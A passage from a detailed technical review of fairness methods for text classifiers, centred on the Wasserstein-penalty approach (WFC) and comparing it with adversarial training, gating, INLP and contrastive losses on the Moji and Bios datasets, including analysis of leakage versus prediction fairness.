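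In 2023 the group did not test whether the differences between WFC and the other methods were significant, because it could not obtain the individual run results behind the averages it had copied. The 2025 paper adds t-tests, in which WFC's lead in fairness over the fine-tuned versions of Adv, Gate and FairBatch on Moji is not significant, but its deficit relative to Adv and Gate on Bios is significant.

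The group also tried two variants. One computes the penalty only on texts that the classifier labels correctly, to target equal opportunity instead of parity. It scored 91.0 for fairness on Moji and 89.0 on Bios, no better than the original. This is not surprising, because a set of only correctly labelled texts has no gaps in true positive rates. The other variant also rebalances the training data, which changed neither accuracy nor fairness by more than 0.3 points.

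### Why the same model has two DTO values

WFC's accuracy and fairness on Moji are the same in both papers, but its DTO is 1.17 in 2023 and 4.29 in 2025. The ideal point behind DTO depends on the set of compared models, and the group added models in 2025. The ideal points can be worked out from the published distances:

| Dataset | Ideal point in 2023 (accuracy, fairness) | DTO of WFC | Ideal point in 2025 | DTO of WFC |
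|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moji | 76.2, 92.0 | 1.17 | 79.5, 91.4 | 4.29 |
| Bios | 83.7, 90.6 | 2.06 | 83.7, 90.8 | 2.22 |

On Moji, DAFair raised the best accuracy from 76.2% to 79.5%. On Bios, the frozen version of Gate raised the best fairness score from 90.6 to 90.8. The origin of the 92.0 for Moji in 2023 is unclear. It is higher than WFC's 91.4, which was the best average in the WFC paper's comparison.

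The new ideal point also changed the ranking. In 2023, WFC had the lowest DTO on Moji, ahead of Adv (1.71) and Gate (1.90). In 2025, Gate came first (3.55), followed by Adv (4.03), and both were ahead of WFC, although none of the three had become more accurate or fairer. The change came from a single added model with a fairness score of only 73.1. Every other model is now more than three points short of the ideal accuracy, so small differences in accuracy affect DTO more than before. Some later tables in the 2025 paper still use the old ideal points, so the value of 1.17 appears there too.

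### Embeddings from a larger language model

Newer language models have surpassed BERT, so Leteno and colleagues repeated the Bios experiment with SFR-Embedding-2_R, which is based on Mistral 7B. This model ranked first on MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings, in July 2024, and it turns each biography into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Here the classifier has a single hidden layer of 300 units, and the attribute model trains on the same embeddings. The group ran and tuned all the methods themselves this time, so the comparison is more reliable than the one with BERT.

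| Method | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.5 | 86.1 |
| WFC | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| WFC, balanced data | 85.1 | 90.0 |
| Adv | 84.8 | 90.3 |
| Adv, balanced data | 84.3 | 91.4 |
| Gate | 85.3 | 83.5 |
| Gate, balanced data | 84.4 | 92.7 |

Better embeddings alone raised accuracy by 3.2 points over BERT but fairness by only 1.0. Adding WFC raised fairness by another 3.9 points, the same gain as with BERT, and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Adversarial training with balanced data was 1.4 points fairer than WFC and 0.9 points less accurate. Gate with balanced data had the highest fairness score, 2.7 points above WFC, but was 0.8 points less accurate than WFC.

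A designer who wants the smallest gap and knows the group of every text should therefore prefer Gate with balanced data. Without balancing, Gate was less fair than a classifier with no fairness method. WFC suits a designer who wants to keep nearly all the accuracy, or who has few group labels.

### Training the attribute model with few labels or none

On Bios, labelled texts from just 1% of the dataset were enough to train the attribute model to 99% accuracy, probably because biographies are full of pronouns. Dialect is harder to recognise, and the attribute model for Moji reached only 88.5%.

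The group then trained the attribute model without any labels from Bios, using two other datasets with gender labels. The Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEC) contains 8,640 artificial sentences written to test sentiment classifiers, and Marked Personas contains 2,700 descriptions that a language model wrote about people.

| Source of gender labels | Attribute model's accuracy on Bios | WFC accuracy | WFC fairness |
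|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of Bios | 99.0 | 82.4 | 89.0 |
| EEC | 98.1 | 82.2 | 88.9 |
| Marked Personas | 98.4 | 82.4 | 88.9 |

The results are nearly the same for all three. To create a harder case, Leteno and colleagues deleted about 40 gendered words, such as "she", "his", "mother" and "king", from Marked Personas. An attribute model trained on the remaining text averaged 75.3% accuracy on Bios, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points across runs.

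They countered this with domain adaptation, which trains a model on one kind of text so that it also works on another. The attribute model then minimises

loss on gender in Marked Personas + η × W₁(hidden vectors of Marked Personas, hidden vectors of Bios)

The second term is small when the attribute model represents the two datasets similarly, and computing it requires biographies but not their gender labels. A second critic estimates the distance by comparing two sets of single vectors, whereas the critic in WFC compares true pairs with shuffled pairs.

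| Attribute model | Its accuracy on Bios | WFC accuracy | WFC fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.3 | 82.5 | 86.8 |
| η = 0.5 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 87.4 |
| η = 1 | 98.0 | 82.4 | 88.7 |
| η = 2 | 95.9 | 82.5 | 87.2 |

With η = 1, WFC came within 0.3 points of the fairness score it reached with labels from Bios. Even the weakest attribute model helped a little, since the classifier without a penalty scored 85.1. But fairness does not closely follow the attribute model's accuracy. Raising that accuracy from 75.3% to 96.5% added 0.6 points of fairness, while a further 1.5 points of accuracy added 1.3 points. The quality of V as a vector probably affects fairness in ways that can't be seen from the attribute model's final predictions.

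This test is easier for the method than many real cases would be. The group deleted gendered words only from Marked Personas, so the biographies still contained them and were easier to classify than the training texts. A dataset with only faint signs of gender would be harder. The group also seems to have reported each adapted model's results from the point in training when it did best on Bios, which a developer without gender labels could not identify. The model without adaptation trained for 20 epochs, while the adapted models trained for 15,000 short rounds, so longer training may explain part of the difference. The group ran no comparable experiment for Moji because it had no second dataset with dialect labels.

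### Language models that classify by prompt

Many developers now classify texts by asking a large language model, for example, whether a comment is toxic. WFC cannot be added to a system that returns only a written answer, because it needs a vector for each text and a network with a hidden layer that the developer can train to turn the vector into a label. A developer can get the vectors from a model with public weights or from a commercial service that returns embeddings, and then train a small classifier on them. The label then comes from this classifier instead of the language model's answer.

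Someone who can only write prompts might ask the model to be fair. Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, tested three such requests in prompts for decisions about comments. The first asked the model to be as fair as possible. The second asked for fairness towards comments that concern religious groups or mention religion, and the third named a specific group, for example comments that mention Judaism or Jewish people.

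Atwood and colleagues point out that prompting is poorly suited to group fairness because the model judges one comment at a time, with the same instruction, while group fairness depends on error rates over many comments. No single decision is group-fair or group-unfair, so a prompt cannot include an example of one for the model to imitate. A prompt also has no equivalent of β. A developer can try stronger wordings and count the resulting labels, but nothing ensures that a stronger wording produces a smaller gap. Leteno and colleagues report that Atwood's study found better trade-offs between fairness and performance with penalties added during training.

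## What changes with the layer and with hard attribute labels

WFC's penalty compares the classifier's last hidden layer with the matching layer of the attribute model. In 2023, Leteno and colleagues also tried using an earlier layer, using the logits, and replacing the attribute model's hidden vector with its predicted attribute. They republished the same figures in 2025. The results for the logits are also relevant to whether a designer should penalise hidden vectors at all.

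### First hidden layer, last hidden layer or logits

These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations. The rows marked "None" repeat the results without a penalty.

| Dataset | Penalised layer | Accuracy | Fairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moji | None | 72.3 ± 0.5 | 61.2 ± 1.4 | 87.9 ± 3.3 |
| Moji | First hidden | 74.3 ± 0.1 | 80.8 ± 1.0 | 85.6 ± 0.6 |
| Moji | Last hidden | 75.2 ± 0.1 | 91.4 ± 0.3 | 86.9 ± 0.2 |
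| Moji | Logits | 73.5 ± 0.0 | 70.2 ± 0.2 | 64.5 ± 0.1 |
| Bios | None | 82.3 ± 0.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 | 98.0 ± 0.0 |
| Bios | First hidden | 81.9 ± 0.2 | 86.7 ± 0.4 | 96.5 ± 0.6 |
| Bios | Last hidden | 82.4 ± 0.1 | 89.0 ± 0.3 | 96.5 ± 0.5 |
| Bios | Logits | 82.1 ± 0.6 | 87.5 ± 0.3 | 87.0 ± 1.1 |

Constraining the last hidden layer gave the fairest classifier on both datasets, and accuracy differed by less than two points between layers. The choice of layer mattered much more on Moji, where the fairness scores spanned 21 points, than on Bios, where they spanned 2.3. On Moji, the first hidden layer came second, with about two thirds of the last layer's improvement in fairness, while the logits achieved only 30%. On Bios, the logits came second with about 60%, and the first hidden layer achieved 40%.

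The poor result for the logits is surprising because, in theory, a penalty there should be harder to evade than one on a hidden layer. Rescaling can lower a hidden-layer penalty without changing any prediction, but shrinking the logits would make every prediction less confident, because softmax is applied to them directly.

### A weaker penalty at the logits

One possible explanation is that the penalty on the logits was weaker. The critic receives the chosen layer's outputs from both networks, which is 600 numbers for either hidden layer, but only 4 for the logits on Moji (two sentiments and two dialects) and 30 on Bios (28 occupations and two genders). At the usual clipping value of 0.01, the critic's steepest possible slope is proportional to the square root of the number of inputs.

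| Penalised layer | Dataset | Critic inputs | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either hidden layer | Both | 600 | 1.25 |
| Logits | Moji | 4 | 0.10 |
| Logits | Bios | 30 | 0.28 |

At the same β and clipping value, a given distance between hidden vectors can therefore add more to the penalty than the same distance between logits, about 12 times as much on Moji and 4.5 times as much on Bios. Penalising the logits at β = 1 may thus resemble penalising the last hidden layer at β ≈ 0.08 on Moji and β ≈ 0.22 on Bios.

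The experiments with different values of β fit this explanation. Leteno and colleagues report that, with β = 0.1 on the last hidden layer, the most accurate model on Moji reached 73.0% accuracy and a fairness score of 68.5, close to the logits' 73.5% and 70.2. On Bios, the logits' fairness score of 87.5 lies between the 87.2 for β = 0.1 and the 89.0 for β = 1. The explanation also accounts for the logits' lower rank on Moji, where the loss of slope is greater.

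Nobody has tested this directly. The group searched over the layer, β and the clipping value, but the papers list only the best settings, so the settings behind the logits rows are unknown. The 2023 search went no higher than β = 2, which would not have made up for a twelvefold difference, but it also included a clipping value of 0.1, which would have more than made up for it. Repeating the logits experiment on Moji with β around 12 would help separate the effect of the layer from that of the penalty's strength.

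The low leakage at the logits may also be partly due to the small size of that layer. The papers define leakage on "latent representations" but do not specify which layer the attacker used in this comparison. If it used the penalised layer, it had only two numbers per tweet on Moji instead of 300, and therefore less information, regardless of the penalty's effect.

The figures suggest this is what happened. A fairness score of 70.2 means a root-mean-square gap of 29.8 points. If the classifier favours the positive label for African American English by that much in both sentiment classes, guessing the dialect from the predicted label alone would be right 50 + 29.8/2 = 64.9% of the time. The reported leakage is 64.5%, so the attacker apparently learned little beyond the label, which would be odd if it had access to the hidden layer of a classifier this unfair.

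### Why an earlier layer might do worse

Penalty strength cannot explain the first hidden layer's results in the same way, because the critic again receives 600 numbers between −1 and 1. Two other explanations are plausible but untested.

The layers above the penalised one may amplify whatever group difference remains. Suppose each of the 300 numbers in the first hidden layer is 0.01 higher for men than for women, so that the average vectors are 0.01 × √300 ≈ 0.17 apart. If every weight into the second hidden layer is 0.1, each of its 300 units receives a sum 0.3 higher for men. The hyperbolic tangent hardly changes values near zero, so the groups' average vectors end up about 5 apart. If the penalty is on the last hidden layer, only the output layer can still amplify the difference.

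Training can reinforce this. On Bios, a penalty on the first hidden layer affects the 230,400 weights below it but not the 90,000 weights between the two hidden layers. Only the classification loss adjusts those 90,000 weights, and it trains them to use any trace of gender that helps predict occupation. A penalty on the last hidden layer affects both sets.

The early layers of the classifier and the attribute model may also share much information unrelated to the sensitive attribute. Both models take the same 768 numbers as input, and their first hidden layers are only one step from that input, so both layers may still encode the length of a biography or whether it concerns medicine. The penalty grows with any dependence between the two vectors, so it would also make the classifier discard such content, some of which helps to predict occupation. Accuracy is slightly lower with the first hidden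 layer, by 0.5 points on Bios and 0.9 on Moji, which is consistent with this explanation.

Measuring dependence at both hidden layers after penalising the first would distinguish the explanations. If dependence were low at the first layer but high at the second, the upper layer would be amplifying what remained. High dependence at the first layer would mean that the penalty had failed there. Another test would pair the classifier's first hidden layer with the attribute model's last one, because the published comparison always changed both layers together and so does not show which network's layer matters.

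The papers also give different numbers of hidden layers for the network. The 2025 preprint still lists one in its appendix, while a diagram in the final version, *Fair Classifier via Transferable Representations*, shows two. Anyone reproducing the comparison should therefore check the released code.

### Replacing the attribute vector with a guess

The second experiment still used the classifier's last hidden vector in the penalty, but replaced the frozen attribute model's hidden vector V with that model's predicted hard attribute label.

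| Dataset | Attribute side of the penalty | Accuracy | Fairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moji | Hidden vector | 75.2 ± 0.1 | 91.4 ± 0.3 | 86.9 ± 0.2 |
| Moji | Hard guess | 72.2 ± 0.1 | 65.0 ± 0.0 | 81.0 ± 0.8 |
| Bios | Hidden vector | 82.4 ± 0.1 | 89.0 ± 0.3 | 96.5 ± 0.5 |
| Bios | Hard guess | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 87.5 ± 0.2 | 92.0 ± 0.2 |

On Moji, using the hard guess removed nearly all of WFC's benefit. Fairness fell to 65.0, close to the 61.2 of a classifier without a penalty, and accuracy returned to that classifier's level. On Bios, the hard guess kept about 60% of the gain in fairness, and accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 0.2 points.

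Leteno and colleagues call the drop in fairness on Bios "not significant" in their text but mark it as significant in their table. The table is more convincing, because the difference of 1.5 points is about nine times its standard error. They presumably used "not significant" to mean that the drop is small.

However, it is unclear which significance test the 2023 paper used. The paper says that a star indicates a p-value below 0.01 in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, but with five pairs of runs, that test cannot give a p-value below 1/32, or about 0.03, even if one method wins every time. Perhaps the group used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test for unpaired samples, which can give a p-value as low as 0.008 with five runs on each side. The same stars appear in the layer comparison, but the differences on Moji are large enough not to depend on them.

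### What a hard guess loses

A hard label discards the attribute model's uncertainty. A tweet with a 51% predicted probability of being in African American English gets the same label as one with 99%. This should matter more on Moji, where the attribute model makes far more errors than on Bios. The hidden vector also differs between texts within a group, for example between tweets with many dialect markers and tweets with few.

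Even a weak attribute model's hidden vectors can be nearly as useful as accurate attribute predictions. On Bios, predictions that were 99% accurate gave a fairness score of 87.5, while vectors from the least accurate attribute model in the transfer experiments gave 86.8.

Another candidate is that a clipped critic can barely respond to a single guess. Suppose that the guess enters the critic as two numbers, (1, 0) for a woman and (0, 1) for a man, and that the groups are equally large. The penalty then equals

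¼ × [average effect of the guess on the score among women − the same average among men]

where "effect" means the critic's score with the guess "woman" minus its score with the guess "man", for the same hidden vector Z. Switching the guess changes the sum entering each of the critic's 512 hidden units by at most 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. The output weights are also at most 0.01, so the two averages can differ by at most 512 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.10, and the penalty cannot exceed 0.026 however unfair the classifier is.

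With hidden vectors, the limit is much higher. If all 300 numbers in V changed from −1 to 1 between women and men, the sum entering each unit could change by 6 instead of 0.02, and the penalty could reach about 7.7. For comparison, a two-class classifier that guesses at random has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. At β = 1, removing all dependence on the hard guess would lower the objective by at most 0.026, so the penalty does little to discourage a useful shortcut.

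Results from other methods suggest that hard attribute labels are not the main problem. Adversarial training also uses them, and it reached a fairness score of 81.5 on Moji with a frozen encoder. The comparison is imperfect because adversarial training used the dataset's own annotations, which don't contain the attribute model's errors.

The leakage figures fit less well with the explanation that the penalty was too weak to matter. The hard guess lowered leakage from the unpenalised 87.9% to 81.0% on Moji and from 98.0% to 92.0% on Bios, a larger drop than the hidden vector produced on either dataset. The hard guess evidently changed the hidden layer, but on Moji it hardly changed the gap in predictions.

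Two variants could separate these explanations. One would give the critic 300 copies of the guess, coded as 1 or −1, so that the input had the same size as V but no more information than the single guess. If fairness on Moji recovered, the problem would be that the signal was too weak. The other would replace the guess with the attribute model's probability, at the same enlarged scale, to show how much losing the model's uncertainty matters.

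### Comparisons missing from these experiments

The experiments used hard labels only for the attribute side of the penalty. The classifier's side was always a hidden vector or the logits, so the fall from 91.4 to 65.0 does not show whether hidden vectors work better than predicted labels on that side. Testing this would require a substitute gradient for argmax, such as the straight-through estimator, and the same critic and attribute vector in both versions.

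The group also did not test class probabilities. These might behave differently from logits because they lie between 0 and 1, and texts with confident predictions contribute little gradient.

All the layers compared belong to the small network on top of the frozen encoder, so "first hidden layer" means the first layer after BERT or DeepMoji. The experiments therefore don't show whether applying the penalty inside the encoder would work better, or what would happen if the encoder were also trained.

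The group selected its settings by DTO, so each row of the table shows only one trade-off between accuracy and fairness. With other values of β, one layer might be fairer at 75% accuracy and another at 72%.

### Evidence about layers from other methods

In *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024) compared edits at different layers of a text classifier, without retraining it. They used LEACE, a linear edit that prevents any linear classifier from recovering the attribute while changing the vectors as little as possible. They applied it either to the last hidden layer or at every linear layer of a three-layer network on top of a language model. They tried editing the vectors for all texts and for only the texts whose class probabilities would change most.

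The experiments used Moji and Bios-2, a two-occupation version of Bios, each in an imbalanced and a balanced form. Each cell gives the fairness score, then accuracy.

| Dataset | No edit | Last layer, all texts | Every layer, all texts | Last layer, selected texts | Every layer, selected texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moji, imbalanced | 61.8 / 79.1 | 75.8 / 68.3 | 75.2 / 66.8 | 75.7 / 72.7 | 77.2 / 71.8 |
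| Moji, balanced | 69.5 / 71.9 | 79.7 / 73.6 | 77.6 / 73.0 | 86.6 / 74.0 | 87.5 / 73.7 |
| Bios-2, imbalanced | 90.4 / 96.7 | 92.8 / 60.5 | 77.3 / 64.0 | 94.5 / 92.0 | 96.7 / 93.2 |
| Bios-2, balanced | 89.7 / 92.4 | 90.6 / 49.9 | 74.8 / 63.8 | 94.6 / 89.3 | 97.5 / 90.6 |

When Kuzmin and colleagues edited all texts, editing only the last layer gave fairer results than editing every layer in all four cases. When they edited only selected texts, editing every layer was fairer in all four, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. Their conclusion that editing every layer is generally fairer therefore holds only for the selective version. Several of the Bios-2 fairness scores vary by more than four points between runs.

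The very low accuracy on Bios-2 after editing all texts shows why these rankings may not carry over to WFC. The later layers had been trained on unedited vectors and had no chance to adjust to the edited ones. A penalty during training changes the vectors gradually, and the later layers adapt as the vectors change.

Older work on tabular data and photographs also supports debiasing late in the network. *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021) keeps a biased encoder and debiases only the layers above it. Debiasing only the last layer improved both fairness measures. On the CelebA photographs, the equal-opportunity gap shrank from 0.290 to 0.052, but accuracy fell from 66.8% to 64.1%. On MEPS, a medical survey dataset, the gap shrank from 0.099 to 0.076 and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

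*Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019) compares a penalty on the model's embeddings with one aimed at sentiment, the property whose bias it measures. At similar levels of fairness, the sentiment penalty preserved more of the text's meaning. This supports the idea that a penalty on a general-purpose vector removes useful information along with the bias, although the paper studies text generation, not classification.

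Some recent image studies select individual weights instead of a layer. Guo, Xia and Shi (2025), in *FairLRF*, split the weight matrix of a fully connected layer into simpler factors and delete the entries that help the disadvantaged group least relative to the other group. They chose fully connected layers because these hold the most weights, not because they had found them most biased. Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025), in *FairFLRep*, find the weights in a trained network that contribute most to unfair decisions and adjust them. Both methods change a network after training, so they offer little guidance on where to place a training penalty.

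### Comparing layers on validation data

The published results make the last hidden layer a reasonable first choice for WFC, but they are too narrow to show that it is the best choice for another dataset. With a frozen encoder, a developer can rerun the comparison with little compute. The comparison should include the last hidden layer, the logits, the class probabilities and a method that uses no penalty, such as rebalancing the training data.

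Each candidate needs its own range of β, because the same value can impose a much stronger penalty at one layer than at another. The developer can then plot accuracy against fairness for every β and compare the curves. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) does this for toxic comments with BERT vectors and a small network, training 20 models for each competing method's curve. Setting a minimum accuracy, for example one point below that of the unpenalised classifier, rules out models that are fair only because they have learned nothing.

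Several random seeds are also necessary. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, finds on the same toxic-comment dataset that fairness typically varies more than predictive performance between training runs. Testing three layers with seven values of β each, and five seeds per combination, would require training the small network 105 times.

The validation set must also contain enough texts from each group in every class. With 50 women and 50 men in an occupation and a true positive rate of about 70%, the standard error of the gap between their rates is around nine points. The mix of groups and classes should match the texts the classifier will be used on. In experiments by Kuzmin and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 72.0% on the imbalanced version of Moji but raised it from 71.9% to 74.0% on the balanced version. A developer who validated only on balanced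 data could therefore expect adversarial training to improve accuracy even if it would lower accuracy in use.

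## Whether removing group information from hidden layers makes predictions fair

Methods that penalise a hidden layer assume that removing gender information from it makes predictions fairer. This is sound when the removal is complete, because full independence between the hidden vectors and gender guarantees demographic parity. It is doubtful that predictions also become fairer as leakage falls, for example that a classifier with 80% leakage treats groups more equally than one with 95%.

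Two hypothetical classifiers illustrate that leakage can be a poor guide to fairness. Each labels biographies as nurse or surgeon, and the biographies include equal numbers of women and men in each occupation.

- The gender-storing classifier has two hidden numbers. One is +1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and the other is +1 for men and −1 for women. The output layer gives the gender number a weight of zero.
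- The coin-toss classifier has one hidden number. For women it is +1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and for men it is +1 or −1 at random.

| | Leakage | Parity gap | True positive rate, women | True positive rate, men | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-storing | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| Coin-toss | 50% | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50 |

The coin-toss classifier's hidden number is independent of gender, since half of the men and half of the women get +1. Parity therefore holds, as the sound form of the argument implies. But equal opportunity fails badly, because within a true class the hidden number depends on gender. For example, any surgeon the classifier labels a nurse must be a man.

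Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, miss this case. Their appendix correctly derives parity from independence, but then concludes that, with balanced classes and groups, the true and false positive rates must each be equal across groups. The proof shows only that the sum of the two rates is equal across groups. With surgeon as the positive class, the coin-toss classifier has true and false positive rates of 100% and 0% for women and 50% and 50% for men, which add up to 100% for each group.

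### Four ways of handling group information

Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the attribute from the hidden vector while the classifier learns to make it fail. The usual implementation puts a gradient-reversal layer between them. This layer leaves the hidden vector unchanged on the forward pass but multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ on the backward pass, so an update that would have made the attribute easier to predict makes it harder. Shen and colleagues use three adversaries and train them to learn different features, so that each removes different information about the attribute.

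Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) edits the hidden vectors after training. It fits a linear classifier that predicts the attribute, takes that classifier's weight vector w, and removes the part of each hidden vector z that lies along w:

z′ = z − (z·w / w·w) × w

Removing the component of the hidden representation z = (3, 4) that lies along the classifier's weight vector w = (1, 1) leaves (−0.5, 0.5), whose dot product with w is zero. That linear classifier can no longer separate the groups, but a new one may separate them along another direction, so the procedure is repeated. Shen's team fitted 300 linear classifiers on Moji. Non-linear information about the group attribute can remain after all these projections.

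Contrastive losses act on the distances between hidden vectors in a batch. With every vector h scaled to length 1, the loss for text i is

contrast(i) = average over texts p in the same category of −log [exp(h_i·h_p / τ) / sum over all other texts q of exp(h_i·h_q / τ)]

A contrast loss is small when texts of one category lie close together and far from the rest. Shen's team trains its classifier to minimise cross-entropy + α × contrast by class − β × contrast by group. The class term pulls texts about nurses together, for example, and subtracting the group term mixes texts about women with texts about men. The parity version computes the group term over the whole batch, while the equal-opportunity version computes it separately within each true class.

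Gating adds the group label to the text's representation instead of hiding it, so an attacker can read the group from the hidden vector without error. The label lets the classifier learn different corrections for each group, and balanced training data makes the classifier less likely to use the label as a shortcut.

### Leakage and fairness across eight classifiers

Shen's team tested whether fair representations lead to fair predictions. They compared methods for making representations fair with FairBatch, the group-wise loss EO_GLB and a classifier with no fairness method. Each classifier had two hidden layers of 300 units. The team trained each one five times, chose its settings by DTO on the validation set, and measured leakage at the last hidden layer.

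| Method | Moji leakage | Moji fairness | Bios leakage | Bios fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9 | 61.2 | 98.0 | 85.1 |
| INLP | 86.7 | 85.6 | 97.6 | 88.6 |
| Adversarial | 78.8 | 90.4 | 88.6 | 90.6 |
| Contrastive, parity | 54.2 | 88.1 | 76.3 | 84.3 |
| Contrastive, equal opportunity | 80.1 | 84.1 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| FairBatch | 88.4 | 90.6 | 98.0 | 89.5 |
| EO_GLB | 85.7 | 90.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
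| Gating | 100.0 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 90.4 |

On Moji, the parity version of the contrastive loss brought leakage close to chance and reached a fairness score of 88.1. Gating scored higher, at 90.1, despite 100% leakage. INLP raised fairness by 24 points while lowering leakage by about one point. On Bios, the classifier with the least leakage had the lowest fairness score, slightly below that of the classifier with no fairness method. Only adversarial training did reasonably well on both measures.

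Shen and colleagues report a correlation between representational fairness (low leakage) and the fairness of predictions of 0.072 on Moji and −0.222 on Bios, and conclude that the two kinds of fairness are essentially unrelated. To calculate the correlation, they fitted a normal distribution to each method's five runs and drew 20,000 random points for each of five families of methods.

The random draws add no evidence beyond the original runs, and there are only eight methods. The averages in the table give correlations of about 0.10 on Moji and −0.58 on Bios. If one treats the methods as a random sample, the 95% intervals are roughly −0.65 to 0.75 on Moji and −0.91 to 0.21 on Bios. Without gating, which stores the attribute by design, the correlations are 0.25 and −0.50. So the experiment can't establish that the correlation is zero. The individual counterexamples are more convincing, because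 they show that a classifier can become much fairer with hardly any change in leakage, and that leakage can fall by more than 20 points without any gain in fairness.

Contrastive losses may also have done poorly on Bios because they work badly with many classes, a problem unrelated to leakage. Shen's team built smaller versions of Bios with two, four, six and eight occupations. The contrastive methods had one of the best DTOs with two occupations and the worst with eight.

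The study also affects how to read the results for WFC. Shen's team say they did not fine-tune the encoder on either dataset, but in 2025 Leteno and colleagues reprinted the same figures for INLP, adversarial training, gating, FairBatch and EO_GLB as results with a fine-tuned BERT. The label is probably a mistake. If so, these methods had no advantage over WFC from their encoder, and WFC is no longer the best method with a frozen encoder on Bios, where gating beats it on both accuracy and fairness.

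### More weight on the Wasserstein penalty

Methods differ in more than leakage, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. Varying the strength of a single method is a cleaner test, and the 2025 WFC paper does this by changing the penalty weight β.

| β | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness | Bios leakage | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Moji leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 98.1 | 50.4 | 99.5 | 85.7 |
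| 1 | 82.4 | 89.0 | 96.7 | 75.2 | 91.4 | 86.9 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 88.9 | 91.8 | 71.4 | 93.7 | 81.1 |
| 10 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 86.1 | 70.1 | 92.7 | 82.5 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 87.9 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 94.7 | 83.0 |

On Bios, raising the penalty weight β from 1 to 100 cuts gender leakage by 19 points, but accuracy and fairness both fall by about one point. On Moji, the same increase raises fairness by 3.3 points and lowers accuracy by 7.3. Leakage on Moji is lowest at β = 5 and then rises gradually, but the fairest trained classifier is at β = 100.

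The Moji row for β = 0.1 is for the barely trained network whose labels are close to random guesses. An attacker still recovers the dialect from it 85.7% of the time, because the DeepMoji input contains information about the dialect and even nearly random weights preserve that information.

An attacker can detect differences between groups that are too small to change most labels, which may explain why leakage is such a poor guide to whether predictions are fair. Suppose a hidden number is always 0.50 for women and 0.51 for men. An attacker can identify everyone's gender with a cut-off between the two values. But an output weight of 3 turns the same difference into a shift of 0.03 in one logit, which changes the label only for texts that were almost tied. The Wasserstein penalty depends on distances, so it can shrink a difference between groups until it hardly affects the labels and still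 leave enough for an attacker to detect.

### What survives adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg had already found that removing an attribute from text representations is harder than it looks. They trained classifiers on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, while trying to remove information about race (inferred from dialect), gender or age. The data was balanced, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. They trained each encoder against an adversary until the adversary predicted the attribute no better than chance, then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker of the same design on the same tweets.

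| Task and attribute | Leakage without an adversary | Leakage after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversary's failure was therefore misleading. For gender and age, most of the original leakage remained. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker for sentiment and race did even better, at 59.7%. Overfitting does not explain the gap between the adversary and the attackers, because attackers also recovered the attributes from the training tweets.

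A likely reason is that the adversary must keep adjusting to an encoder that changes with every update, whereas the attacker can train on fixed vectors for as long as necessary. WFC's critic has the same problem as the adversary, so a low penalty during training is weak evidence of low dependence.

Elazar and Goldberg tried several ways to strengthen the adversary. Using five adversaries at once reduced leakage for sentiment and race to 54.8%, but with ten the classifier could no longer learn its main task. Setting λ to 5 kept sentiment accuracy at 50%. They also found rarer words in the tweets for which the attackers consistently identified the author's race. Training had updated the vectors for those words less often, which may be why the vectors kept their association with one group.

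These experiments show that adversarial training often fails to remove an attribute. They measured leakage and accuracy on the main task but not the gaps between groups in predicted labels, so they do not show whether the remaining information made the predictions unfair. In the experiments by Shen's team, adversarial training gave some of the fairest labels despite leakage of 79% and 89%.

### Two neighbouring comparisons

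In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) looked for a link between fairness and association bias, such as a tendency to connect "he" more strongly than "she" with certain occupations. Association bias differs from leakage, which concerns whether a vector reveals the group behind a text. They measured association bias in 13 language models with three standard tests. They measured fairness by comparing how well each model's guesses for a missing word matched the words that women and men had chosen for the same sentences.

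RoBERTa-base was among the most biased models on one of the tests but had the smallest gap between women and men on one of the two fairness measures. Cabello and colleagues conclude that bias and fairness are uncorrelated, but they report only the sign of each correlation. When the correlations are calculated from the sizes of their published scores, five of the six lie between −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth is about 0.61, meaning that more biased models tended to have larger gaps. That could be chance among six comparisons of 13 models, but "uncorrelated" is too strong a conclusion from these results.

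They argue that the link is weak because the words describing a group are often not the words its members use. They cite a finding that Democrats on Twitter mention Trump and the Republican Party more often than Republicans do. Correcting a model's associations with "Republican" could therefore mainly affect how well it handles tweets by Democrats.

Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, come closer to addressing leakage, though they study recommender systems. Most of their models compress the list of films a user has liked into a hidden vector and then recommend 40 others. They train one classifier to predict the user's gender or age group from the hidden vector, and another to predict it from the recommendations. They score both classifiers by AUC, the area under the curve of true against false positive rates, where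 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

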